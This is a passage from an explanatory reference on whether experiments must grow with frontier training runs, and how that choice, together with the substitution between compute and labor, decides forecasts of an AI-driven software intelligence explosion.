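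Researchers also disagree about how small a useful run can be. Earlier surveys found scaling laws unreliable when fitted to models with fewer than 100 million parameters. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on a model with 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

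Small models need this effort because good settings are rarer for them. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9 percent of combinations of settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Settings tuned on a small model also transfer to a larger one with little adjustment.

Even a thorough search takes little compute at the smallest size. If training data grows in step with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at 268 million parameters takes about 4,500 times as much compute as one at 4 million. Trying 256 combinations at 4 million therefore takes about 6 percent as much compute as that one larger run. At 34 million, the same search takes about as much as four of the larger runs. The compute needed for either search stays the same as frontier models get larger.

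The remaining difficulty is the distance between the small runs and the large one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) shows that a small error in the exponent matters more the further researchers extrapolate, with the uncertainty growing as the logarithm of the distance. Laboratories can reduce this uncertainty by doing more small runs, so it doesn't necessarily favor a δ of 1, even though the simplest way to keep it constant is to make the test runs grow with the frontier.

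To see how many more, suppose a laboratory spreads n test runs evenly over two orders of magnitude of compute, fits a straight line in logarithms, and extrapolates d orders of magnitude beyond the largest of them. If the floor is known and every run has the same amount of random noise, the variance of the forecast is proportional to

(1 + 3(d + 1)²) / n

When the frontier grows tenfold, d might go from 3 to 4, which raises the numerator from 49 to 76. The laboratory then needs 55 percent more small runs to forecast a model ten times larger with the same precision, which corresponds to a δ of only 0.19.

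So random noise gives the frontier-relative measure little support. The larger danger is that the line bends somewhere beyond the test runs, because no number of runs below the bend will reveal it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* warns that such a bend can occur when the optimization method or the data changes.

### Rankings that change with scale

Optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training, show how this can happen. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 of them and found that the advantage of the best alternatives over AdamW, the usual choice, shrank as models grew, falling to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. Rankings also often changed during training, so researchers who stopped a test early could pick the wrong optimizer. Much of the advantage that earlier work reported came from poor tuning of AdamW, which a bigger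 experiment wouldn't necessarily fix.

*Survey of Optimizers* (2026) concludes that researchers should test every method at several model sizes, with several amounts of training data for each size. This multiplies the number of experiments but doesn't by itself require the largest experiment to grow as frontier models do.

Even with such a grid, researchers may be unable to tell whether one method scales better than another. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues, 2026) found that fitting a separate scaling law to each optimizer gave unstable results because the estimated parameters were highly correlated. The fits were more reliable when all optimizers shared the same exponents and each differed by a constant factor. This makes comparisons from small runs practical, but it assumes that optimizers don't differ in their exponents, and such differences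 would make an optimizer's advantage grow or shrink with scale.

Small runs can be just as misleading about data. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained combinations of model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per run. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. They warn that these numbers may not hold for large models. Small models benefit from careful filtering because they have little room for low-quality text, while many recipe changes are meant to stop very large runs from failing, a benefit that small runs can't show. The Forethought notes cite a study that found filtering does more harm than good once a laboratory has enough compute. If so, a team that relied only on small runs would discard text that its largest model could use.

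### Finding an idea and confirming it

Most of this evidence concerns confirmation, where researchers already have a candidate and want to know whether it will work at full size. To discover an improvement, they must also pick it out from many ideas that don't work, and scale affects this differently.

Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent innovation may look modest in a small run, so researchers may drop it before testing it at a size where it matters. Josephson's example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models, for which memory wasn't a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. Conversely, the Forethought notes argue that as runs grow, the gain from a scale-dependent idea becomes so large that even a careless test reveals it. For example, a badly built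 Transformer in 2026 would still easily beat an LSTM. On this view, compute can substitute for labor, because a bigger experiment partly replaces the judgment researchers need to recognize a good idea early.

Small runs also make some ideas look more promising than they are. Ho reports that Alex Paino, who worked on training GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Laboratories can screen ideas in small runs and then test only the promising ones in larger runs.

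This makes a laboratory's δ depend on how it divides its compute between the two steps. Suppose it screens 1,000 ideas in small runs that together take 0.1 times the compute of its largest run, then tests the best 10 at 5 percent of the largest run each, which takes another 0.5 times. If the largest run grows tenfold, screening takes the same compute as before, but confirmation takes ten times as much. The total rises from 0.6 to 5.1 times the compute of the original largest run, so δ is 0.93, even though 99 percent of the experiments are small and haven't changed.

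If screening had taken 0.5 and confirmation 0.1, the total would have risen from 0.6 to 1.5, for a δ of 0.40. Another tenfold increase would raise the total to 10.5, for a δ of 0.85. As long as one necessary step grows with the frontier, that step eventually takes most of the compute. A constant δ between 0 and 1 is therefore only an approximation, and an estimate from past data may be too low for a future with much larger models.

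The history of the Chinchilla rule shows how small runs can mislead researchers and how researchers can correct the error. The 2020 study extrapolated the wrong rule from small models, so developers trained several large models on too little text. Later work traced much of the error to choices such as how to count parameters and how long to warm up the learning rate, which matter most in small models. Researchers could probably have avoided the mistake with better small experiments, but they had no way of knowing that at the time.

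Davidson argues that algorithmic progress didn't slow when frontier-sized experiments became scarcer, which suggests that laboratories have coped well enough with small runs. Josephson replies that the runs now called "small" are much bigger than they used to be. Leading laboratories now run experiments on dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which are small only compared with their largest training runs. If they need experiments of that size, δ is well above zero, but they may be running them only because they have the chips.

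### What past innovations cost

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) has the most direct data on how experiments have grown. Barnett listed 36 innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, all in pre-training or hardware efficiency. For each, he went back to the original publication and added up the compute for every model its authors trained. Training for the 2017 Transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in total, all on one machine with eight chips.

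Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most of these were better ways of doing the same calculation, such as splitting it across many chips, so their inventors didn't need to finish training a model. Some still needed thousands of chips for a short time. For the other innovations, the number of operations used rose by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95 percent interval from 1.86 to 3.38. The speed of the hardware that researchers used rose by a factor of 2.14 a year.

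Barnett also asked how many of these innovations would have been possible under a legal limit on compute. About half would still have been possible if researchers had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. He concludes that such limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

In his catalog, however, a budget of 2 × 10²¹ operations, about what GPT-2 took, would have covered 17 of the 22 innovations published before 2023 but only 4 of the 14 published since. The same budget went from generous in 2019 to seriously restrictive by 2024. That is hard to reconcile with a δ of zero unless researchers were using far more compute than they needed.

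The catalog also suggests a plausible size for x. DeepSeek-V3's final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. We can compare this with the compute used for the five innovations that DeepSeek developed or tested itself.

| Innovation | Operations in reported experiments | Final run as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 1.7 × 10²³ | 19 |
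| Multi-head latent attention | 1.6 × 10²³ | 21 |
| DeepSeekMoE (mixture-of-experts) | 1.2 × 10²³ | 28 |
| Fill-in-middle training | 8.6 × 10²² | 38 |
| A new way of balancing load between experts | 2.8 × 10²¹ | about 1,200 |

Each total usually covers several models, so x would be higher for a single experiment. Counting failed attempts would lower the multiples. An x between about 20 and 1,000 seems reasonable for this kind of work, a range that includes Davidson's example of 100.

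### A rough estimate of δ

Barnett's growth rates allow a rough calculation of δ, which is this reference's own and not his. If the compute behind an innovation grows by a factor g each year while the largest run grows by a factor h, then

δ = ln g / ln h

Cunningham and colleagues report that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Barnett summarizes his trend as a doubling each year, which gives a δ between 0.43 and 0.50. His more exact figure for operations, 2.53-fold growth a year, gives 0.58 to 0.67. This figure is better to use because the size of the largest run is also measured in operations. His full interval of 1.86 to 3.38 widens the range for δ to 0.39 to 0.88.

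So the best single guess is about 0.6. If that were right, x would have grown by about 80 percent a year, as researchers learned to draw conclusions from runs that were smaller relative to the frontier.

This number could be wrong in either direction. Several problems make it too high. Barnett measured the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. He found that projects with more hardware used more operations, and he expects researchers short of compute to run smaller tests and stop unpromising ones sooner. He also totaled the compute for each publication, whereas δ describes a single useful experiment. If the number of models in each publication rose by 30 percent a year, compute per experiment grew only 1.95-fold a year, and δ would be about 0.44. The most recent entries also include DeepSeek's tests for a model it was about to train, a stage of work the older publications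 leave out.

Other omissions make it too low. Barnett counted the research that introduced an idea but mostly left out the later work showing that it still held at scale. As the screening example shows, that later work is the part most likely to grow with the frontier. His catalog includes published work from OpenAI and DeepMind but misses innovations that such companies use only in their closed models. These companies often have the largest runs to protect from a bad decision. The catalog also omits unsuccessful experiments, but including them would change δ only if their share of the total had changed.

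The two growth rates also describe different groups. Most of the innovations came from researchers who weren't preparing a frontier run, so the size of the largest run may have had little influence on their experiments. Their budgets and the largest run could both have grown because chips got cheaper and AI attracted more money. In that case, we couldn't infer anything about what experiments require from the ratio of the two growth rates.

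### Reinforcement learning and other post-training

Barnett's and Gundlach's data cover only pre-training, but much of the progress since 2024 has come from post-training, especially reinforcement learning. No one has published a comparable measurement of how gains from post-training change with scale.

Reinforcement learning probably needs models of a certain minimum size. A model learns from its successful attempts, so it must succeed at least occasionally. The Forethought notes report that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. Ho thinks training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, although the same idea became important for models the size of GPT-4.

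However, experiments may require a minimum model size without that size rising as the frontier grows. Once a laboratory has a model good enough to learn from its own attempts, it can use that model for thousands of experiments while its largest model keeps growing. The minimum then stays fixed, which is compatible with a δ of zero. Supporting the frontier-relative measure would take further evidence, such as rankings of reinforcement-learning methods that change between a mid-sized model and the largest one. Ho cites a 2025 study in which changes to the method altered the slope of the training curve, so such reversals are possible. The Forethought notes add that the main benefit of reinforcement learning may be that models improve on unfamiliar tasks, and nobody has an agreed way to measure that at any scale.

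Post-training also changes how much compute an experiment needs, for a reason unrelated to extrapolation. Researchers can start from a model that has already been pre-trained, so they don't have to repeat pre-training. Suppose pre-training takes 100 units of compute and post-training takes 1, the typical proportion before 2024. A test that repeats all of post-training on the full-sized model then takes 1 unit, so the compute for one complete run is enough for 101 such tests. If the laboratory later expands post-training to 100 units, a full test takes 100 units and a complete run takes 200, which is enough for only 2 tests. The compute needed for a full test has grown a hundredfold while the largest run has only about doubled, which gives a δ of nearly 7 over that period.

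Researchers can avoid some of this by stopping tests early or using a smaller model, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5. How much they can avoid depends on whether the first part of a reinforcement-learning run predicts the rest. Once post-training is a stable share of training compute, the compute it uses will grow only as fast as the largest run, and δ for full-length tests will fall back to 1. Data from the transition years could therefore make experiments look much more dependent on the frontier than they will be later.

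## Carrying the choice into a forecast

Whitfill and Wu worked out when algorithmic efficiency, A, would grow explosively if AI systems could do everything a human AI researcher does and the laboratory running them got no new chips. In their equations, explosive growth means that A passes every finite level before some fixed date. The condition depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, and the two compute measures give opposite estimates of σ. Whether better algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments matters just as much, and the two measures also differ on this.

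### When progress explodes at fixed hardware

With AI researchers included, the production function is

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K_res, H + A·K_inf/c)^λ

Only A changes over time. Human labor H, research compute K_res and inference compute K_inf stay fixed, and so does c, the compute needed to run one AI researcher at the starting level of efficiency.

Whether A explodes depends on how steeply the right-hand side rises with A. If it is proportional to A^p, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(p−1), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is above 1, the doublings shorten by a constant factor and infinitely many fit into a finite time, while for p below 1 each takes longer than the last. The term A^φ contributes φ to p, and the rest depends on how research effort F changes as AI researchers multiply.

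- If σ is below 1, F approaches a ceiling set by research compute. Near the ceiling, extra researchers add almost nothing, so p is just φ. An explosion requires φ above 1.
- If σ equals 1, F is K_res^γ · L^(1−γ), where γ is compute's weight. Once AI researchers far outnumber people, L is proportional to A, and p is φ + (1−γ)λ. An explosion requires this sum to be above 1.
- If σ is above 1, the compute term in F becomes negligible as labor grows, and F rises in proportion to L. An explosion requires φ + λ above 1.

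When φ is below 1, we can restate these conditions using the returns to research, r = λ/(1−φ). (From here on, r no longer stands for a price.) With substitutes, an explosion requires r to be above 1. When σ is exactly 1, it requires r(1−γ) to be above 1, so r must be above 2 if compute's weight is one half. With complements, no value of r is high enough. At that same weight, for example, an r of 1.2 produces an explosion only with substitutes.

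These conditions describe the long run, after AI labor has grown enormously. At first, one percent more labor raises research effort by a percentage equal to labor's share of spending, whatever σ is. If that share is one half and r is 1.2, progress at fixed hardware initially slows down even with a σ of 2. Labor's share then rises, and progress can accelerate once labor has grown 25-fold and its share passes five sixths. With a σ of 0.5, the share falls toward zero instead. Cunningham and colleagues warn of the opposite pattern, a "growth spurt" in which progress accelerates for a while and then stops accelerating because a bottleneck has weakened the feedback loop. A few months of data from an automated laboratory could therefore mislead a forecaster in either direction.

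The frontier-relative measure replaces K_res with E = x·K_res/K_tra. If the laboratory keeps dividing the same chips in the same way, both K_res and K_res/K_tra stay constant, and the three conditions are unchanged. So at fixed hardware, the choice of measure affects the forecast through the value of σ (about 1.5 to 2.6 for total compute, and near zero for the ratio) and through the effect of better algorithms on experiments.

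### Do better algorithms buy more experiments?

In the equation above, a gain in A produces more AI researchers but no more experiments, because K_res counts raw hardware. Davidson's reply in the Forethought note was that efficient algorithms make experiments cheaper too. If they do so by the same factor, and we ignore the human researchers, effort becomes

F(A·K_res, A·K_inf/c) = A · F(K_res, K_inf/c)

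We can factor out A because doubling both inputs doubles effort. The right-hand side of the production function is then proportional to A^(φ+λ), so an explosion requires φ + λ > 1, whatever the value of σ. Complementarity between the inputs doesn't make this condition stricter, because neither input falls behind the other.

This assumes that experiments and AI researchers gain equally in efficiency, which they may not. In the online discussion of Whitfill and Wu's work, participants gave each its own efficiency level and its own φ, with the same λ for both. They found that if the two are complements, an explosion requires φ + λ to be above 1 for both kinds of efficiency, unless φ for cognitive labor is above 1 on its own. For instance, if λ is 0.6 and φ is 0.6 for AI labor but 0.3 for experiments, the sums are 1.2 and 0.9, so experiments hold research back and there is no explosion.

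Tadepalli found the same kind of rule for two other complements, the efficiency of AI researchers and their capability, meaning the share of research tasks they can perform. The slower of the two sets the long-run pace. He estimated returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). An explosion occurred in 49 percent of his simulations. His model leaves out experiments, and with his other values unchanged, adding them as a third complement could lower that percentage but not raise it.

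### Why the gain can cancel

Under the frontier-relative measure, experiments that need less compute don't help if the laboratory also uses its better algorithms to train a better flagship model. Suppose the laboratory has 100 units of research compute and its largest run takes 10. If a useful test takes a hundredth as much compute as the largest run, or 0.1 units, the laboratory can run 1,000 tests.

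Now suppose the laboratory's algorithms become ten times more efficient. A test that used to take 0.1 units takes 0.01, so the laboratory could run 10,000 of them. But its 10-unit flagship run now produces a model that would previously have taken 100 units. A test a hundredth of that size would have taken 1 unit before and now takes 0.1, so the laboratory can still run only 1,000 tests at that relative size.

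Effective research compute is A·K_res and the effective size of the largest run is A·K_tra, so A cancels from their ratio. Chan and colleagues rely on this cancellation to rule out a software explosion under the frontier-relative measure.

### Holding the target still

The laboratory could instead keep the flagship model's capability fixed and train it with less and less compute. In the example, the flagship run would fall from 10 units to 1 and each test from 0.1 to 0.01, so the laboratory could run 10,000 useful tests. K_res/K_tra would rise in proportion to A, and the condition would again be φ + λ > 1. Whitfill and Wu raised this possibility in the online discussion of their work but said they needed to think about it more. Another participant agreed that a laboratory could do it "at least for a while".

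A laboratory with fixed compute can gain experiments by shrinking its largest training run, but only as far as that run can shrink without losing capability. In Cunningham and colleagues' extreme case, capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. A laboratory that starts with an A of 1 and a T of 10,000 has a capability of 10,000. It can reach the same capability with an A of 100 and a T of 100, but not with a smaller T, however good its algorithms are. The gain in experiments therefore stops once the largest run has shrunk a hundredfold. The limit would be much further away if the laboratory could keep finding algorithms that work at small scales.

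Progress of this kind would give the laboratory more AI researchers, but not better ones. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls it an "efficiency explosion", or more precisely a labor explosion, and points out that such models don't describe growing intelligence. He treats them as a rough lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors smarter. It is doubtful that extra copies are a good substitute for better researchers. Tadepalli observes that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Freezing the target is more promising if the frozen model is already as good as the best human researchers.

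After a long period of efficiency gains, the laboratory could use them all at once in a full-sized run. If A had risen a thousandfold, that run would have a thousand times the effective size of the frozen target, but the laboratory would have tested its algorithms only at or below the target's size. A skeptic who accepts the frontier-relative measure because small runs can mislead should expect some of those algorithms to fail in the full-sized run. The laboratory could scale up in stages and fix the failures, but it would then need larger experiments again.

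### The condition for values in between

Using the frontier exponent δ, we can derive a single condition that covers both measures. The derivation is this reference's own.

Measure everything in effective compute. The laboratory has A·K_res for research, and one useful experiment takes an amount proportional to (A·K_tra)^δ. The number of useful experiments is therefore proportional to

A·K_res / (A·K_tra)^δ = A^(1−δ) · K_res / K_tra^δ

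With hardware fixed, experiments grow as A^(1−δ) while AI labor grows as A. If σ is below 1 and δ is above 0, experiments are the input that falls behind, so research effort eventually grows only as fast as they do. The right-hand side of the production function is then proportional to A^(φ + λ(1−δ)), and an explosion requires

φ + λ(1−δ) > 1

or, when φ is below 1, r(1−δ) > 1. Setting δ to 0 gives Davidson's condition, and setting it to 1 gives Whitfill and Wu's condition for complements. If σ equals 1, the same steps lead to r(1−γδ) > 1. If σ is above 1, r only has to be above 1, whatever δ is.

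| Returns to research, r | With complements, an explosion requires δ below |
|---|---|
| 1 or less | impossible |
| 1.2 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 |
| 1.9 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3.2 | 0.69 |

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9, which allow a δ of at most 0.17 at the low end and 0.47 at the high end. The rough estimate of δ from past innovations was 0.6, which would require an r above 2.5. An r of 2.5 is within two of their three 90 percent intervals, but close to the top of one of them.

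Even when an explosion remains possible, a small δ can delay it by years. Chan and colleagues ignore compute bottlenecks and calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 17 months after full automation, using a λ of 1.40, a φ of −0.01 and a starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months. If we keep their numbers but assume that useful experiments limit research throughout, the same increase takes 25 months with a δ of 0.1 and 55 months with a δ of 0.2. With a δ above 0.28, progress never speeds up.

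The derivation assumes that δ is the same whether the largest run grows through more chips or better algorithms, which may not be true. If experiments grow because some problems appear only with huge numbers of chips, better algorithms on the same hardware wouldn't make them bigger. If experiments need a fixed amount of raw computation however good the algorithms are, δ is 0 in the accounts, but better algorithms don't yield extra experiments, and Whitfill and Wu's stricter condition applies.

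A laboratory can also freeze its target partially, letting the effective size of its largest run grow only as A^τ, with τ (tau) between 0 and 1. The condition then becomes r(1−δτ) > 1. If r is 2 and δ is 1, any τ below 0.5 satisfies this. With a τ of 0.4, a millionfold gain in efficiency would raise the effective size of the largest run about 250-fold while reducing its physical compute to about a four-thousandth. The model would still improve, so the laboratory would get more than a labor explosion. But it would have to leave most of its training capacity for other uses, which might be difficult with competitors building larger models.

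### The r that goes with each δ

Multiplying r from one source by δ from another would be a mistake. Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, and the growth of effort depends on how we count experiments.

Suppose that labor, research compute, the largest run and algorithmic efficiency have each tripled every year, and that compute accounts for half of research spending. Cunningham and colleagues use similar growth rates, count experimental compute as raw hardware, and get an r of 1. The next table shows the result when we instead count useful experiments with the formula above.

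| δ | Yearly growth in useful experiments | Yearly growth in research effort | Implied r | r(1−δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9-fold | 5.2-fold | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3-fold | 3-fold | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | none | 1.7-fold | 2 | 0 |

Davidson's reply helps the case for an explosion less than it first appears to. If better algorithms have been reducing the compute each experiment needs, the condition is easier to meet, but researchers must also have run many more experiments than you would estimate from the hardware figures, and made less progress per unit of effort. A higher δ raises the implied r, but never enough to offset the factor 1−δ.

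With these growth rates, no δ gives an explosion if the inputs are complements. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when post-training and other parts of the process are included. With that figure and the rest unchanged, r(1−δ) is 1.02 when δ is 0 and 0.82 when δ is 0.5. For an explosion at a δ of 0, efficiency has to grow faster than labor and compute combined, which here means more than ninefold a year. The requirement is lower if labor takes more than half of the budget, and higher if it takes less.

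### How much faster, and for how long?

A forecast includes how much and how soon research speeds up, as well as whether progress explodes. A laboratory that doesn't meet the condition for an explosion could still speed up a great deal, and one that meets it might take years to do so. The following table shows how much research effort rises when labor grows and the number of useful experiments stays fixed, with equal weights on labor and experiments.

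| σ | ρ | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 266 | about 250,000 | none |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

With ten times the labor, the highest result for research effort is little more than twice the lowest, but with a thousand times the labor it is 133 times the lowest. The pace of progress depends on effort to the power λ, which is below 1 when some work is duplicated, so duplication narrows the gap. If λ is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in labor speeds progress up about 16-fold with a σ of 2, about 6-fold with a σ of 1 and 1.4-fold with a σ of 0.5.

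The ceilings also depend heavily on the equal weights, which imply that compute accounts for half of research spending today. Ho and Whitfill guessed that the share was 59 to 75 percent. With those shares, the ceiling falls from 32 to between 14 and 4 at a ρ of −0.2, and from 5.7 to between 3.7 and 2 at a ρ of −0.4.

In the Forethought note, Davidson considers a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible, and one below 30 times fairly implausible, because he can list many things that abundant labor could do with the same chips. AI researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, improve every part of the software and come up with better ideas to test. He also cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. At a ρ of −0.4, that sixfold gain alone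 would exceed the ceiling of 5.7. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but they concern AI research, while most estimates of ρ come from other industries and ignore differences in how smart or fast the workers are.

His two other arguments are about changing how research is done. First, estimates of ρ tend to be higher over longer periods, possibly because firms need time to reorganize around a more plentiful input. Fast AI systems might reorganize in days or weeks. Second, there may be several routes to better AI, such as improving the software around a model or generating better training data, and a laboratory could choose whichever needs the least compute. The CES function treats research as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link, but if there are alternative routes, a shortage of compute stops progress only when it blocks all of them.

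These arguments make a ρ of −1 hard to believe. They are weaker against a ρ of −0.2, which Davidson himself includes in his most likely range. He suggests that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labor has grown by about five orders of magnitude. In the table, though, when labor has grown a thousandfold, research effort is already three times as high with a ρ of 0 (a σ of 1) as with a ρ of −0.2. He put the chance that effective training compute would grow by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware, at 10 to 40 percent.

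A ceiling on effort also limits how long faster progress can last, because ideas keep getting harder to find. Suppose δ is 1 and unlimited AI labor immediately raises effort to its ceiling M. A then grows at M^λ · A^(φ−1) times today's rate, and its growth slows to today's rate once A has risen by a factor of M^r. The next table uses φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, so r = 1.2, and assumes that efficiency is tripling every year when automation begins.

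| σ | Ceiling M | Efficiency gain before the pace falls back to today's | Time taken | Gain over the same time at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3-fold | 7 months | 2.0-fold |
| 0.71 | 5.7 | 8-fold | 14 months | 3.6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32 | 64-fold | 19 months | 5.8-fold |

Epoch AI researchers wrote that a σ of 0.7 would end a software explosion before efficiency improved by an order of magnitude, and Davidson couldn't tell where that figure came from. The middle row may explain it, since the formula gives an improvement of less than an order of magnitude for any r below about 1.3.

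A lower δ makes the speed-up last longer, because the number of experiments keeps growing. With a δ of 0.6 instead of 1, the gain in the middle row rises from 8-fold to about 55-fold, although the model still doesn't produce an explosion. A σ of exactly 1 needn't produce one either. If δ is 1 and labor starts at a thousand times today's level, efficiency would grow about 30,000-fold over four years before the pace fell back to today's. Most people would probably call that an intelligence explosion even though it fails the formal condition.

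With a σ of 2 and the same thousandfold increase in labor, the equations predict that A reaches infinity in about four months. That can't be right, because the equations assume that every improvement feeds back into research immediately. Ord shows that if each cycle of the feedback loop takes some minimum time, progress can still grow faster than exponentially but can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large the gain from each cycle. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate until the cycles could get no shorter, continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off. A full training run can take three months, so a laboratory that needed one for each generation would complete only one or two in those four months.

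Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* adds another limit, on how much research can be done in parallel. Neither limit depends on how we measure compute. They matter most when σ is above 1, because at a σ of 0.5 the acceleration would stop long before reaching either one.

### When the hardware grows

A forecast covering more than a few months has to allow for new chips. If research compute and the largest run both triple every year, a laboratory has nine times as much research compute after two years. Leaving aside better algorithms, it can then run nine times as many useful experiments under the total-compute measure, but no more than before under the frontier-relative measure. With complements, the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to the number of experiments. At a σ of 0.71, the ceiling would rise from 5.7 to 51 under the total-compute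 measure and stay at 5.7 under the other.

The two measures diverge only when the largest run grows. If a laboratory used all its new chips for experiments and kept training flagship models of the same size, both measures would give a ninefold increase. A forecast therefore has to project K_tra as well as total compute.

Suppose the largest run remains a constant share of all compute K. Useful experiments are then proportional to (A·K)^(1−δ), so chips and algorithms affect them in exactly the same way. If σ is below 1 and AI labor is abundant, efficiency eventually settles at a steady growth rate of

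g_A = g_K · r(1−δ) / (1 − r(1−δ))

where g_K is the growth rate of compute and both rates are in logarithms. This holds as long as r(1−δ) is below 1. With an r of 1.2 and compute tripling every year, the results are as follows.

| δ | Long-run yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| 1 | slows toward zero |
| 0.8 | 1.4-fold |
| 0.6 | 2.8-fold |
| 0.4 | 17-fold |
| below 0.17 | explosive |

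When δ is 1, algorithmic progress fades even though the lab keeps buying chips, because its larger flagship runs absorb the whole increase. Models would still improve through the extra training compute. Under the total-compute measure, progress is steady even when r is too low for an explosion. With an r of 0.5, for example, efficiency would eventually triple every year.

More capable AI can also help pay for chips and design them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth becomes explosive when these economic and technological feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produced an explosion within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance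 that a feedback loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

These loops are weaker under the frontier-relative measure, but they don't disappear. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, extra revenue buys experimental compute, which improves algorithms, and training compute, which improves models directly. Their model has no link between the size of training runs and the compute each experiment needs. If we add one, and all uses of compute grow together, the contribution of experimental compute is multiplied by 1−δ, so it falls to zero when δ is 1. The loop through training compute still works. A forecaster who rules out a software explosion because research depends on frontier-relative compute could therefore still expect AI progress to accelerate, at a speed limited by how quickly companies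 can build chips and data centers.

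## Finding out which measure a published forecast uses

Few forecasts state which measure of compute they use, and some don't mention that there is a choice. You can usually tell which one a forecast uses by asking four questions about its model.

- What is the compute input? Find the equation for research effort and see what it combines with labor. It may be compute for experiments, but it may also be the inference compute that runs AI researchers, or nothing at all.
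- Does the input shrink relative to the largest training run? Look for a division by K_tra, which sometimes appears only in the prose, as a remark about experiments "at the frontier" or "at scale".
- Do better algorithms make experiments cheaper? If they do, algorithmic efficiency multiplies the compute input as well as the labor input. A model that holds experiments constant while software improves assumes that they don't.
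- What σ does the model assume, and between which inputs? Authors may give ρ instead, or no number. A formula that multiplies a power of labor by a power of compute has a σ of 1.

These questions apply to the data as well as the equations, because a forecast can use one measure to estimate past returns to research and the other to project the future.

The table below applies the questions to seven models, including two not discussed earlier. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates progress after AI has fully automated AI research. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding.

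| Model | Compute input | Divided by the largest run? | Do better algorithms yield more experiments? | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought (Eth and Davidson) | None, only headcount | No | Argued in the text, absent from the equations | None |
| Davidson and Houlden | Compute for experiments, held constant | Not in the equations, but partly in the estimate of returns | No | 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Compute for experiments | No | No | 1 |
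| AI Futures Project | Compute for experiments, to the power 0.65 | No | No | 0.87 |
| Davidson and colleagues | Research paid for out of economic output | Left implicit | Left implicit | Bottlenecks allowed for |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Compute for experiments | No, but they call the question unclear | No | Not needed for today's conditions |
| Tadepalli | Inference compute | Does not apply | Does not apply | 0.61, between tasks |

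### Forecasts that start from headcount

Eth and Davidson estimate the returns to research by comparing the growth of AI software with the growth in the number of human researchers. They discuss compute separately, as one of two obstacles that might prevent an explosion, along with the months it takes to train each new model. On compute, they argue that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past and could continue to do so.

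Under the total-compute measure, an estimate based on headcount has to be corrected for growth in compute. The frontier-relative measure requires no such correction if the number of frontier-sized experiments has stayed about the same.

Davidson and Houlden had to decide how big this correction should be. Their simulation includes compute explicitly:

Ṡ = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = (b·L)^α · (c·C)^(1−α)

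S is the level of software, R is research effort, C is compute for experiments, and L is cognitive labor, which grows in proportion to S. a, b and c are constants, and α is 0.5. The equations hold C fixed and don't divide it by K_tra or multiply it by S, so they use the total-compute measure.

Their r differs from the one used so far. It equals λα/β, which already accounts for fixed compute, so progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. Their median of 1.2 corresponds to returns of 2.4 in the earlier notation.

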